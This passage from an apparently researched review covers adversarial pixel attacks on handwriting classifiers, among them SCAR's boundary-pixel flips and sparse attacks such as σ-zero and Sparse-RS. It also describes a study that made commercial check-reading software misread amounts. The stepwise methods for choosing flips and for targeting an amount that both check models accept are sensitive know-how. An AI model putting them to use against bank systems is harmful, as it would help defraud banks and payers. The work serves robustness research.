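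That holds only if the black box allows thousands of queries. Estimating all the derivatives takes 785 queries, one for the original image and one for each pixel, so 30 rounds take 23,550. An ink-only attacker can skip the blank pixels, about 81% of an average MNIST image, which lowers the total to around 4,500. The classifier must also return all ten scores with high precision, and it must accept unrounded pixel values, because a change of 0.001 would disappear when the attacker saved an ordinary image file.

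### Predicting which digits are vulnerable

The same mathematics offers a possible warning sign, the condition number, which measures how strongly small changes in an input can affect the output. For ink-only changes, Beerens and Higham define it as

```
μ(x) = (largest over digits j of Σ_i |A_ji| · x_i) / (largest |F_j(x)|)
```

Each term in the sum is the absolute value of a derivative times the amount of ink in the corresponding pixel. If the condition number μ is 20 and no pixel changes by more than 1% of its value, no score can change by more than about 20% of the largest score. Digits with a high condition number should therefore be easier to attack.

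Digits with a higher condition number are slightly easier to attack. Over 1,000 correctly read digits, the correlation between the condition number and the size of change needed was −0.33 for Algorithm 3 and −0.34 for Algorithm 4, so the condition number accounts for only about 11% of the variation. The corresponding correlation for unrestricted L2 changes was stronger, at −0.52. Beerens and Higham suggest that this is because ink-only changes are larger, which makes the straight-line approximation less accurate. The condition number also leaves out the gap between the top two scores. If they are almost tied, a digit can be easy to attack even when its scores barely move.

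### What a cutoff would do to altered ink

Beerens and Higham did not test any reader that binarizes its input, and they left black-and-white images to future work. But the definitions show what a cutoff would do.

If the cutoff is 0.5 and each pixel can change by up to a quarter of its value, a stroke pixel at 0.9 can fall only to 0.675, which still comes out black. It would have to lose more than 44% of its ink to cross the cutoff. An edge pixel at 0.55 has to lose only a little more than 9%, and it can fall to about 0.41, which comes out white. Gray pixels just below the cutoff can cross in the other direction. A pixel at 0.45, for example, can rise to about 0.56. Only pixels that start between 0.4 and about 0.67 can cross at this limit.

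That range is narrower than the one available to L-infinity changes of 0.3, which already contains few MNIST pixels. Binarization should therefore erase most of the blotchy shading that Algorithm 3 produces. It should also disrupt the black-box version, because raising a pixel by 0.001 almost never moves it across the cutoff.

The protection is weaker against Algorithm 4, which has no limit on the fraction. An attacker who knew about the cutoff could lower a stroke pixel from 0.9 to 0.49 and make a white hole in the digit. But the hole would be a conspicuous pale spot in the gray image, and the attacker still couldn't turn blank paper black. If the image is already pure black and white when the attacker gets it, the fractional limit rules out any change for any ε below 1, because an ink pixel must either stay at 1 or drop to 0. An attacker then has to flip whole pixels and hide the flips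 along the edges of strokes.

Cleaning only the background would help much less than full binarization. In *Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification*, Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira (2019) considered removing the background of attacked signatures because attacks usually spread noise over the whole image. Their usual preprocessing also sets every pixel below a cutoff to 0 and leaves the ink in its original grays. If an attacker had lightened a stroke pixel from 0.9 to 0.675, such a step would leave it at 0.675.

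### Attacks on other handwriting

Ink-only attacks have had little testing beyond MNIST, but other attacks have worked on other handwriting. In *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Beerens and Higham attacked TrOCR, a program that reads whole lines of text. In one case they made it read "may not" as "may now". When they tried to make it output the word or word fragment it had ranked tenth most likely, they succeeded about 25% of the time. They used ordinary L2 changes, which could alter the background as well as the ink.

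El Khayati, Semma and colleagues (2026), in *Threats to Arabic Handwriting Recognition*, ran black-box attacks on four small convolutional networks that read single Arabic letters. They used two collections of letters, IFHCDB and AHCD. Three attacks went directly at the networks: random noise, Square, which adds square patches, and Pixle, which rearranges existing pixel values. For the other two, they computed FGSM and PGD changes on a fifth network and tried the altered letters on the four targets. The table shows the percentage of letters read correctly:

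| Collection and network | Untouched | Random noise | Square | Pixle | Borrowed PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFHCDB, MobileNet | 98.1 | 28.2 | 23.9 | 0.0 | 85.2 |
| IFHCDB, SqueezeNet | 95.0 | 46.3 | 41.8 | 0.0 | 58.8 |
| IFHCDB, ShuffleNet | 97.8 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 0.0 | 10.9 |
| IFHCDB, MnasNet | 92.0 | 24.7 | 9.6 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| AHCD, MobileNet | 94.9 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 50.0 |
| AHCD, SqueezeNet | 95.0 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 84.1 | 65.7 |
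| AHCD, ShuffleNet | 95.2 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 17.8 |
| AHCD, MnasNet | 86.1 | 9.1 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 19.8 |

Transferred FGSM attacks gave almost the same results as transferred PGD attacks. Pixle was the strongest attack in most rows, but it fooled SqueezeNet on only 11.4% of the AHCD letters. El Khayati and colleagues leave the reasons for such exceptions to future research.

They describe the altered letters as almost indistinguishable from the originals to the human eye, but they give neither a limit on the size of the changes nor the number of queries. The results for random noise give reason to doubt that description. Arabic has 28 letters, so a network that always gave the same answer would be right about 3.6% of the time, and random noise reduced two of the networks to that level on AHCD. Higham says that random changes are regularly found to be much less effective than calculated ones,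 so the noise was probably heavy.

Of the five attacks, Pixle comes closest to an ink-only attack because it reuses values already in the image. But it can move a black value onto blank paper, which an ink-only attack can't do, and that black pixel would survive binarization.

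## Attacks that flip black and white pixels

A pixel that changes all the way from white to black crosses any cutoff, so binarization can't remove it. The attacker has to find a few flips that fool the classifier but that a person won't notice. Balkanski and colleagues built SCAR (Shaded Combinatorial Attack on Recognition systems) to do this. It uses only the classifier's confidence scores, and on MNIST it gets nearly every digit misclassified.

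### Choosing pixels one at a time

An untargeted attacker looks for the image within k pixel flips of the original that has the lowest score for the correct digit. There are about 3.5 × 10^16 ways to choose seven pixels out of 784. Testing them all would take more than 1,100 years at a million queries per second.

Attacks designed for grayscale images cannot simply be reused on black-and-white ones, because rounding each pixel to black or white erases their small changes. An attacker could enlarge the steps until every change flipped a pixel, but an attack such as PGD changes nearly all the pixels at once, so it would flip a large part of the image.

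The simplest version of SCAR, which Balkanski and colleagues call Vanilla-SCAR, is a greedy search. It tries flipping each pixel on its own and records the gain, which is how far the flip lowers the score for the correct digit:

```
gain(p) = F_y(x′) − F_y(x′ with pixel p flipped)
```

Here x′ is the image as altered so far and y is the correct digit. The search keeps the flip with the largest gain and repeats from the new image. It stops when the classifier outputs a different digit or after k flips. A targeted version instead keeps the flip that most raises the score of the chosen wrong digit.

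Each flip takes about 784 queries, so seven flips take about 5,500. That is expensive if the service charges per query, but testing every set of seven pixels would take about six trillion times as many queries.

A greedy search can miss the best combination of flips. Two flips might have no effect separately but fool the classifier together, and the search would skip both. The number of flips it finds is therefore an upper limit on the minimum needed.

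The greedy search also has a problem with visibility. Nothing stops it from flipping a pixel in the middle of blank paper.

### What SCAR adds

SCAR tries to make its changes less visible by flipping only boundary pixels, which have at least one pixel of the opposite color among their eight neighbors. A flip there makes the edge of a stroke slightly rougher. SCAR needs somewhat more flips than the greedy search because it has fewer pixels to choose from, but Balkanski and colleagues judged the result much less noticeable. They show example images but report no test with human readers.

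The boundary changes as SCAR flips pixels. When SCAR blackens a white pixel beside a stroke, the white pixels around it become boundary pixels too, so a small spur can grow outward. SCAR can also cut into a stroke from the side. Strokes in a 28-by-28 image are only a few pixels wide, so much of the ink lies on the boundary from the start.

The other addition saves queries. Before scanning the whole boundary, SCAR checks a short list of pixels:

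- the eight neighbors of the pixel it flipped last
- any pixels that had a large gain when it last checked them

In the MNIST test, a large gain means at least 0.1. If any pixel on the list reaches that, SCAR flips the one with the largest gain. Otherwise it scans the boundary and flips the pixel with the largest gain there, however small.

Both shortcuts rely on patterns that Balkanski and colleagues illustrate by attacking Tesseract, a free text-reading program, with an image of the printed word "idle". Most pixels with a large gain had a neighbor with a large gain, and the pixels that mattered most at one step often mattered at the next. Most other flips made the program more confident in the correct word, so choosing pixels at random would have been inefficient.

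In a made-up example, a 35-pixel image shows a 1 as a vertical stroke. The classifier gives the 1 a score of 0.90.

```
     1  2  3  4  5  6  7
A    .  .  .  #  .  .  .
B    .  .  .  #  .  .  .
C    .  .  .  #  .  .  .
D    .  .  .  #  .  .  .
E    .  .  .  #  .  .  .
```

Suppose that blackening C7, at the right edge, lowers the score to 0.62, more than any other single flip would. The greedy search makes that flip and then blackens C1, which lowers the score to 0.35 and raises the score for an 8 to 0.41. The attack has succeeded with two flips and about 70 queries, but it has left two specks on blank paper.

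SCAR never tests C7 or C1 because neither touches the stroke. The 15 boundary pixels are the five black ones and the ten white ones beside them.

| Step | Pixels checked | Gains of 0.1 or more | Flip | Score for the 1 afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 15 boundary pixels | C3: 0.18; A5: 0.13 | C3 | 0.72 |
| 2 | The eight neighbors of C3, and A5 | D3: 0.22; A5: 0.12 | D3 | 0.50 |
| 3 | The eight neighbors of D3, and A5 | A5: 0.14 | A5 | 0.36 |

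If the 8 now scores 0.40, the attack has succeeded with three flips. D3 had a gain of only 0.05 at the first step, too small to put it on the list, but it became useful once its neighbor C3 was black. A5 stayed on the list from the start because of its early gain. The three flips only thicken the stroke, and they took about 35 queries, as many as the greedy search uses for one flip.

The shortcuts probably help less at the start of a real attack. If a network classifies a digit with a confidence of 0.9999, the first few flips may each lower the score by far less than 0.1, so SCAR has to scan the whole boundary for each one. Stopping at the first large gain can also lead to an extra flip, because a better pixel may lie elsewhere on the boundary.

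### The test on MNIST

Balkanski and colleagues binarized MNIST by turning every value of 128 or more (out of 255) to 1 and the rest to 0. They then trained five classifiers on the binary images:

| Classifier | Accuracy on test digits |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a linear classifier) | 91.9% |
| Support vector machine | 94.1% |
| Fully connected network with two hidden layers | 98.0% |
| Convolutional network | 99.0% |
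| LeNet-5 | 99.0% |

The test images were ten randomly chosen examples of each digit, all of which the classifier had read correctly. The limit k was one fifth of the number of ink pixels in the image. In an average MNIST digit, about 149 pixels (19%) hold any ink, and the cutoff turns some of those white, so the limit is fewer than 30 flips for an average digit and lower for a thin 1.

The greedy search fooled the convolutional network on 80% of the images by flipping at most seven pixels, less than 1% of the total. The test used only 100 images, so the margin of error is about eight percentage points, but the network's 99.0% accuracy offered little protection. SCAR needed slightly more flips but far fewer queries.

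The researchers compared both with two existing attacks that change few pixels and that they could adapt to binary images. SimBA picks a pixel at random, flips it, and keeps the flip if the score for the correct digit falls. Pointwise first scatters random black and white specks over the image until the classifier makes a mistake. It then restores the pixels one by one, keeping each restoration if the classifier still gets the digit wrong.

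| Attack | Success on MNIST, convolutional network | Success on EMNIST letters, LeNet-5 | Number of flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | close to 100% | close to 100% | fewest |
| SCAR | close to 100% | close to 100% | slightly more than the greedy search |
| Pointwise | about 85% | about 98% | between SCAR and SimBA |
| SimBA | about 40% | about 65% | most |

SimBA reaches its 40% with very few queries, then stops improving because it has already made all the flips it is allowed. It keeps any flip that lowers the score, even slightly, so it uses many of its flips on pixels that hardly matter. On images of whole handwritten numbers, with about 50,000 pixels each, it succeeded less than 20% of the time because its flips were spread over several digits.

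Pointwise has an advantage that these success rates don't show. It needs to know only whether the classifier's answer is wrong, so it works on a system that returns the winning digit and no scores. SCAR can't run on such a system, because it has no gains to compare. Pointwise also had the highest success rate of the four on Tesseract, where an attack counted only if the program read a different English word. (SCAR and the greedy search did well there too. For around half of the 100 four-letter words, flipping one pixel was enough.)

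The results also cast doubt on an earlier measurement. Schott and colleagues, who devised Pointwise, found that their network with binarized inputs misread half the digits once an attacker could change 11 pixels. The greedy search made the network it attacked misread 80% of digits with seven flips. The networks differed, so the comparison is loose, but Pointwise generally leaves more flips in place than a greedy search would, and the figure of 11 probably overstates the robustness of Schott's network.

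### Seven chosen pixels and 47 given ones

An attacker who can change each pixel's brightness by up to 0.3 can push about 47 pixels of an average digit across a cutoff of 0.5. That is nearly seven times as many pixels as the greedy search usually needs to flip, but the brightness attack is less successful. Schott and colleagues' binarized network still classified 64% of digits correctly at the 0.3 limit.

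The image determines which 47 pixels can flip and whether each goes from white to black or from black to white. The attacker can choose only which of them to flip, which allows 2^47 different binary images, or about 1.4 × 10^14. The attacker who may flip any seven pixels has about 250 times as many images to choose from, and can put the changes wherever the classifier is most sensitive.

SCAR keeps to the edges of strokes, as the shading attacker does, yet it succeeds almost as often as the greedy search, so this restriction is not what holds the shading attacker back. The shading attacker can change only the thin gray rim that shrinking the images happened to leave, while SCAR can flip edge pixels that were pure black or pure white in the original scan and build outward from one flip to the next.

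The number of changed pixels is a poor measure of an attack's danger by itself. A defense that leaves 47 pixels open to change may be safer than one that leaves seven, if the attacker can choose which seven.

### Classifiers that resist many flips

Balkanski and colleagues proved two theorems showing that some simple classifiers of binary images withstand many pixel flips on at least some images, so no attack is guaranteed to fool every classifier with only a few flips.

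The first theorem says that for images of d pixels and m classes, there is a linear classifier for which every class contains at least one image that withstands

```
d/4 − √(2d · ln m) / 2
```

flips. With 784 pixels and ten classes, this is 196 − 30, or about 166 flips.

The proof uses ten random patterns, each of which sets every pixel to black (1) or white (−1) by a coin toss. Two such patterns differ in about half their pixels, or 392, and the chance that a given pair differs in 332 or fewer is at most 1 in 100. Ten patterns make 45 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair is that close is at most 45%. In at least 55% of random draws, therefore, every pair differs in more than 332 pixels, and one such draw is enough to prove that the classifier exists.

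The classifier uses the ten patterns as its weights. It scores an image against a pattern by adding 1 for each pixel that matches and subtracting 1 for each that doesn't. An image identical to the first pattern scores 784 for its own class. It differs from every other pattern in more than 332 pixels, so its score for any other class is below 784 − 2 × 332 = 120, and the correct class leads by more than 664. Flipping a pixel lowers the correct score by 2 and raises the score for any other class by at most 2, so each flip narrows the lead by at most 4. An attacker therefore needs more than 664 / 4 = 166 flips to change the classification.

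Error-correcting codes rely on the same idea, keeping valid messages far apart so that a few wrong bits can't turn one into another. Code designers can choose the messages, but designers of digit readers have to work with the digits people write, and a handwritten 4 and a handwritten 9 may differ in only a few pixels. The theorem covers only the ten protected images in the proof, which look like television static.

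The second theorem covers a typical image instead of a specially chosen one, but only for two classes. By this theorem, there is a classifier for which a random image from either class withstands at least √d / 8 flips on average, or 3.5 flips for 784 pixels.

This classifier just counts. It assigns an image to one class if fewer than half the pixels have the value 1 and to the other if more than half do, and it settles ties by looking at the first pixel. To change the answer, an attacker has to push the count past 392. A random image usually has a count near 392, but rarely exactly there. The proof shows that at least half of all images are at least √d / 4 = 7 away from the middle. Even if the other half needed no flips at all, the average would be 3.5. (The bound is cautious. The count in a random image has a standard deviation of 14, which puts the true average at about 11 flips.)

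Random images are again a poor substitute for handwritten digits. Each pixel in a random image is black or white with equal probability, so about half of the image is black. An average MNIST digit has ink in less than a fifth of its pixels, so the counting classifier would put practically every digit in the same class. An attacker would need hundreds of flips to change its answer, but the classifier would be useless for telling digits apart.

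Both classifiers are robust because they don't have to recognize handwritten digits. The theorems show that an attacker isn't guaranteed to succeed against every classifier, but they don't guarantee that a bank's trained network will resist attack. Proving that a few flips can't change a trained network's answer on a particular digit requires other methods.

### Sparse attacks since SCAR

Attacks that change few pixels are called sparse. Most newer ones can set a changed pixel to any gray value, so their results on MNIST don't apply directly to black-and-white images.

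Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, present a white-box attack that uses derivatives to look for the smallest number of changed pixels. The obstacle is that a count has no useful derivative. It jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a pixel changes at all and stays at 1 however much further the pixel moves. They replace the count with a smooth approximation, where δ_i is the change to pixel i:

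```
sum over all pixels of  δ_i² / (δ_i² + 0.001)
```

A change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 of a pixel, while a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. The attack can now use derivatives to search for an image that the classifier misreads and that has a low count. This tends to leave many tiny changes, so after each step the attack also cancels every change below a threshold. It raises the threshold while the classifier misreads the digit and lowers it while the classifier is right.

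Cinà and colleagues ran the attack on the whole MNIST test set against two adversarially trained convolutional networks. It eventually fooled both networks on every digit, changing a median of 16 pixels on one and 9 on the other. The best competing attacks of the same type needed a median of 18 on each.

They also compared it with attacks that work within a fixed number of pixels. The table gives the percentage of digits fooled:

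| Attack | First network, 24 pixels | First network, 50 pixels | Second network, 24 pixels | Second network, 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 83.7 | 99.98 | 98.1 | 100 |
| Sparse-RS | 79.5 | 96.4 | 98.9 | 99.96 |
| Sparse-PGD (better of two versions) | 82.8 | 99.7 | 67.9 | 98.6 |
| PGD-ℓ0 | 74.0 | 99.9 | 61.9 | 94.2 |

Sparse-RS is the surprise, because it is the only black-box attack of the four. On the second network it slightly beat σ-zero at 24 pixels, with an average of about 240 queries per digit. The greedy version of SCAR would spend more than three times that on its first flip. (The comparison flatters Sparse-RS a little, since 24 pixels is a looser limit than seven.)

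Sparse-RS starts by changing as many pixels as its limit allows, then repeatedly swaps some of them for others chosen at random, keeping a swap only if it brings the classifier closer to a mistake. This lets it replace a useless pixel without exceeding the limit. SimBA also picks pixels at random, but it isn't designed to replace weak choices.

In a 2024 version of the paper, Cinà and colleagues ran σ-zero for 100 steps instead of 1,000. It still fooled both networks on every digit, but the median number of changed pixels rose from 16 to 22 on the first network and from 9 to 13 on the second.

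The number of pixels an attack needs to change depends heavily on its search method. Kanzow and Weiß (2025), in *A Modified Exact Penalty Approach for General Constrained ℓ0-Sparse Optimization Problems*, trained a convolutional network that read 99.22% of the MNIST test digits correctly, then attacked it with three methods on the same 100 training images. On average, the first method needed to change about 11 pixels, the second about 17 and the third about 29. Anybody who had tried only the third method would have thought the network more than twice as robust as the first method showed it to be.

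Their approach uses the exact number of changed pixels rather than an approximation. It gives each pixel an extra variable that must be 0 if the pixel changes and may be positive if it doesn't. At its best positive value, the variable adds a fixed reward. Each changed pixel removes that reward, so the total lost is proportional to the number of changed pixels. The method at first allows solutions that break the rule linking each pixel to its variable, then raises the penalty for breaking it until the rule holds. The 11-pixel and 29-pixel results come from solving this formulation with different procedures. The 17-pixel result comes from a simpler, much faster method that works on the count directly.

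### Why derivatives mislead about whole flips

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) presents the newest of these attacks and describes every sparse attack as a local search with a way of proposing changes and a rule for accepting them. The greedy version of SCAR proposes every possible flip and accepts the best one, while SimBA proposes a random flip and accepts any improvement. Sparse-PGD uses the derivatives to propose changes and accepts them all.

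The study used color photographs, not digits, to measure how well derivatives predict the effect of changing one pixel completely. On nine networks trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects was only 0.10 to 0.28. On ImageNet it ranged from −0.21 to 0.04, so the predictions were useless or slightly misleading. A whole flip is too large a change for a derivative to predict well, which supports Balkanski and colleagues' decision to measure each flip with a query.

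Derivatives were better at showing which way to change a pixel. A color pixel has eight extreme settings, since each of its three color values can be at its minimum or maximum. On the nine CIFAR-10 networks, the setting that the derivatives pointed to was the best of the eight in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance. An attacker on binary images doesn't need this help, because a binary pixel can change in only one way.

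The new attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), swaps pixels as Sparse-RS does but uses derivatives to favor promising ones. It keeps a swap only if the classifier moves closer to a mistake. This acceptance rule mattered most. When GRS accepted every swap instead, the share of photographs that the classifier still labeled correctly rose by 9 to 29 percentage points.

A calculation in the paper shows why, using an image of 1,024 pixels, 50 of which are helpful to the attacker. The attack may change 20 pixels, and it needs ten of those to be helpful. If the derivatives give no information and the attack accepts every step, it succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps. If it swaps pixels at random and keeps only improvements, it needs about 300 steps on average.

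Rechecking the pixels after each change also matters. GreedyPixel, another attack in the comparison, changes one pixel at a time as SCAR does, but it ranks the pixels only once, on the untouched image. With five pixels to change, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 61.1% of the photographs correctly under GreedyPixel, 6.8% under Sparse-RS and 6.0% under GRS. SCAR measures the gains again after each flip, which takes more queries but catches cases like D3 in the example, where one flip makes another useful.

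σ-zero left 26.7% in the same test, which looks inconsistent with its strong results on MNIST. Part of the reason may be that it counts the three values of a color pixel separately, while this test counts whole pixels. Digits have one value per pixel, so the two counts agree on MNIST.

### Which attacks give a valid black-and-white image

A reader that accepts only binary images would reject or round any gray pixel, and rounding can undo an attack. The attacks therefore differ in how directly they apply to binary digits:

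| Attack | Access | Result when the original is binary |
|---|---|---|
| SCAR and its greedy version | Scores | Always binary |
| SimBA and Pointwise, as adapted to flips | Scores for SimBA, the winning digit for Pointwise | Always binary |
| Sparse-RS | Scores | Binary, since every new pixel gets an extreme value |
| Pixle | Scores | Binary, since it reuses existing pixel values |
| GRS | Full | Can contain grays left over from its random start |
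| σ-zero, Sparse-PGD, PGD-ℓ0 | Full | Can contain grays |
| The methods of Kanzow and Weiß | Full | Can contain grays |

Sparse-RS would need a small adjustment to be efficient on binary images. It sets each new pixel to black or white at random, so about half its choices would change nothing. GRS would produce binary images if it started from full flips instead of random values, because it sets every pixel it adds later to black or white.

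*Pixle*, an attack by Pomponi, Scardapane and Uncini (2022), has a similar inefficiency on binary digits. It copies a small patch of pixels to random positions elsewhere in the image and keeps the copy that most lowers the correct class's score. On CIFAR-10 photographs, this fooled one network every time, with an average of 119 queries and about 27 changed pixels. The paper doesn't test it on MNIST. On a binary digit, copying white onto white or black onto black does nothing. Because ink covers less than a fifth of the pixels, fewer than a third of random pixel copies would flip anything.

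Pomponi and colleagues also describe a version that copies each pixel over the one most different from it. On a binary image, every copy would flip a pixel. Another version swaps two pixels instead, which would keep the number of black pixels the same, so a check that only counted them would not detect the attack.

None of these later attacks restricts its changes to the edges of strokes, so their pixel counts should be compared with those of the greedy search, which can also put specks on blank paper, rather than with SCAR's. An attacker could add SCAR's boundary rule to Sparse-RS by choosing new pixels only from the boundary. This would make the changes less visible while keeping the random swaps, which take little computation, but the smaller choice of pixels would probably raise the number of flips, as it did for SCAR.

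## Altered amounts on bank checks

A check gives its amount twice, in digits and in words, and check-reading software compares the two. Changing a few pixels so that the software reads a 4 as a 7 is therefore not enough, because the amount in words is still "four". Balkanski and colleagues got past this safeguard in commercial software on only 19 of 111 checks, and they had advantages that someone depositing a check wouldn't normally have.

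### Two readings of one amount

Bankers call the amount in digits the courtesy amount and the amount in words the legal amount. The software binarizes the check image, cuts out both amounts and passes each to its own model. Each model returns a short list of likely amounts with a confidence score for each. If the models' top amounts differ, or if either top amount has a low confidence score, the software flags the check for review.

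Requiring two models to agree on the amount works very well against accidental errors. Suppose that each model misreads 5% of checks, that their errors are independent, and that when both err, they give the same wrong amount one time in ten. They would then agree on a wrong amount for 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.025% of checks, or one in 4,000.

An attacker can make both models err on the same check, so that calculation no longer applies. But the attacker still has to make both models read the same wrong amount, and a mistake that is easy to cause in digits may be hard to cause in words. For example, a 4 looks like a 9, but "four" looks more like "five" than "nine". If the digit model reads a $401 check as $901 and the word model reads it as "five hundred one", both are wrong, but the check still goes to review because the amounts don't match.

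As a search problem, with F_C for the digit model, F_L for the word model and t for any amount other than the true one, the attacker wants to

```
maximize     F_C(x′)_t + F_L(x′)_t
subject to   both models ranking t first,
             and at most k flipped pixels
```

The attacker maximizes the two scores because, if t ranked first by only a small margin, the confidence would be low and the software would still flag the check.

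### Digit strings and printed words

Before attacking checks, Balkanski and colleagues attacked single characters and then whole numbers from ORAND-CAR-A, a set of 5,793 images of amounts from the checks of a Uruguayan bank. Each image has two to eight digits and, unlike MNIST images, some background noise. They binarized the color images, trained a model to read them on 2,009 of them, and attacked a random selection of the other 3,784.

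The reader outputs the whole number at once instead of cutting it into single digits. A convolutional layer picks out strokes, and three more layers pass information along the string in both directions. Its precision was 85.7%, which would have won the 2014 competition that used these images but is far below the 99% that similar networks reach on MNIST. This is partly because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. A reader that got each digit right 97.5% of the time would read only 86% of six-digit numbers correctly.

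SCAR and its greedy version fooled this reader about as reliably as they had fooled the MNIST network. Pointwise also had a high success rate and used few queries, but it flipped more pixels. The limit on flips was again a fifth of the average ink per digit in the string. A longer number therefore gives the attacker no extra flips, but it gives more digits to choose from, and a misreading of any one of them counts as a success.

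SCAR made Tesseract read the printed words "test" as "fest" and "full" as "fall", but it succeeded less often on words than on digits. Balkanski and colleagues suggest that this is because most strings of letters aren't English words, whereas any string of digits is a valid number.

### The attack on commercial software

For the last stage, they licensed software from companies that supply most of the major US banks with check-reading systems for mobile deposits, but they don't name the products.

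The main difficulty was choosing which wrong amount to target. On an unaltered check, both models usually read the true amount with near-total confidence. Other amounts get tiny scores or are missing from the models' short lists of candidates, so the true amount may be the only one on both lists. Balkanski and colleagues therefore began with an untargeted attack on each model, which lowered its confidence in the true amount and brought other candidates onto its list. They then took the lower of the two models' scores for each candidate, chose the candidate for which it was highest, and ran a targeted attack on each model to push that amount to the top.

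The invented scores below show why they compared the lower scores. The check is for $401, and the untargeted attacks have just finished.

| Amount | Digit model | Word model | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| $401 (true amount) | 0.30 | 0.35 | not eligible |
| $901 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| $501 | not listed | 0.44 | 0 |
| $701 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The wrong amount that each model rates most likely has almost no probability under the other model. $701 isn't ranked first by either model, but it is the only wrong amount that is reasonably likely under both.

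The attack made both models read the same wrong amount on 19 of 111 checks, or 17.1%. In one case the software read a check for $401 as $701, with at least 80% confidence in both the digits and the words. In others it read $562 as $862, $72 as $92 and $2 as $3. With so few checks, the underlying success rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 25%.

Balkanski and colleagues call a success high-confidence if both models give the wrong amount a confidence of at least 50%. They report that 76.5% of the 19 successes met this standard, but that can't be exactly right because it would be 14.5 checks. Thirteen out of 17 would give 76.5%, but the paper doesn't mention a group of 17. The true count is probably between 13 and 15, so around 12% to 14% of all the checks produced a confident wrong reading. A bank could require more than 50% confidence, but it would then have to review more legitimate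 checks. The paper doesn't say how many of the attacks would have succeeded under a stricter cutoff.

The high-confidence successes took the following effort on average:

| Part of the check | Pixels flipped | Queries | Queries per flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount in digits | 11.77 | 1,615 | about 137 |
| Amount in words | 14.85 | 8,757 | about 590 |
| Both | 26.62 | 10,372 | about 390 |

Fewer than 27 flipped pixels are very hard to see in an image 1,000 pixels wide. Attacking the words took only slightly more flips than attacking the digits, but more than five times as many queries. The extra queries were probably needed because SCAR searches for pixels to flip along the outline of the writing, and a line of handwriting has a much longer outline than a few digits.

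A success rate of 17.1% is far below the nearly 100% that SCAR achieved on single digits. Balkanski and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the two independent readings, which are very likely the main reason. But they don't report how often they fooled one commercial model without the other, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the cross-check and how much from better recognizers.

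### What the test assumed

The software gave the researchers the confidence scores that SCAR needs. A customer who deposits a check normally learns only whether the bank accepted it and for how much. Balkanski and colleagues report no attack that works on the check software without the scores. Such an attack would be harder than one on single digits, because an attacker who sees only that the software flagged a check can't tell whether the two models were close to agreeing on a wrong amount.

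A bank would also almost certainly notice ten thousand queries with nearly identical images of one check, and some defenses monitor for such repeated queries. The researchers avoided this problem by querying their own licensed copy of the software. Few attackers could do the same because access to such software is limited, and Balkanski and colleagues describe the cost of each query as significant.

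Balkanski and colleagues also altered image files rather than paper checks. A standard personal check in the US is six inches wide, so at 1,000 pixels across, each pixel covers about 0.15 millimeters. An attack on paper would have to reproduce marks of that size exactly, and the marks would then have to survive a photograph taken at a slight angle in uneven light and another round of binarization. Any of these steps could shift a mark to a neighboring pixel or remove it. They report no test with printed checks, so their success rate applies only to digital images.

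Even a successful attack gives the attacker little control over the amount. The method targets whichever wrong amount is easiest to get the two models to accept, which need not be larger than the true one. In the four published examples, the gain would have been $300, $300, $20 and $1. Anyone who looks at the check can still read $401, so a payer who disputes the withdrawal can use it as proof.

The test showed that commercial recognizers have the same weakness as laboratory ones, and that using two models to check each other reduces the weakness but doesn't eliminate it. It didn't show that a depositor could have carried out the attack against a working bank.

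### How criminals alter checks

Check fraud is a large problem, though estimates of losses vary widely. Balkanski and colleagues cite an estimate of $1.3 billion for 2018, from a survey by the American Bankers Association. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond cites an estimate of $21 billion for 2023, from reports by private fraud-detection firms. The two figures come from different kinds of sources, so comparing them doesn't show how much losses grew.

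Check fraud is nevertheless rising in the US. According to EPCOR (2026), a payments association, banks filed 119% more suspicious activity reports about checks in 2025 than in 2020. Nasdaq Verafin (2025), which sells fraud-detection software, counted 11% more cases of check fraud over the past year across more than 2,700 financial institutions, while the number of check transactions fell by 7%, so cases per transaction rose by about 19%. In the UK, by contrast, FF News reported that losses from check fraud fell by 41% in the first half of 2025.

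Federal Reserve Financial Services' *2026 Risk Officer Report* (2026) draws on a late-2025 survey of more than 400 risk professionals at financial institutions. Of the institutions, 63% had seen attempted check fraud in the previous 12 months. Counterfeit checks had increased for 32% of respondents, check washing for 21% and forgery of the payee for 18%. In check washing, a thief removes the ink with chemicals and writes in a new payee or amount. All three methods deceive people as well as machines, because the text the criminal wants read is actually on the check.

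Recent prosecutions also involve physical theft and forgery. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Aspiring Rapper Among 3 Defendants Charged* (2026) describes an indictment over more than 50 stolen Treasury checks and hundreds of others, worth over $8.1 million in total. Prosecutors allege that the defendants forged endorsements or altered the names and addresses, and opened bank accounts to receive the money. Barbee (2026) reports in *3 Houston USPS mail carriers, 2 others accused of check theft scheme* that three Houston mail carriers and two other people face federal charges over an alleged scheme to steal checks from mail routes and sell them.

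Some check-fraud rings study how to get past a bank's defenses. *A check-fraud ring's playbook, and how banks caught on* (Pape, 2026) describes a Florida ring that drilled its recruits to avoid setting off bank alerts. *Check fraud ring stole $7M from nine banks, credit unions* (Pape, 2026) covers an indictment that quotes the text messages that got deposits past fraud controls.

None of these surveys or cases includes fraud by adversarial pixels. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried it, since a bank that discovered such a misreading might blame an ordinary software error. But criminals have little reason to try it, because changing the payee on a stolen check can bring in thousands of dollars and requires no knowledge of image recognition.

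### Newer document readers

The kind of check software tested in 2020 has separate modules for finding, reading and comparing the amounts. Many newer document readers are vision-language models, which transcribe an image of a whole page or answer questions about it. Researchers have attacked several of these models since late 2025, but none of the studies gives separate results for handwriting or measures how often an attacker can change a number.

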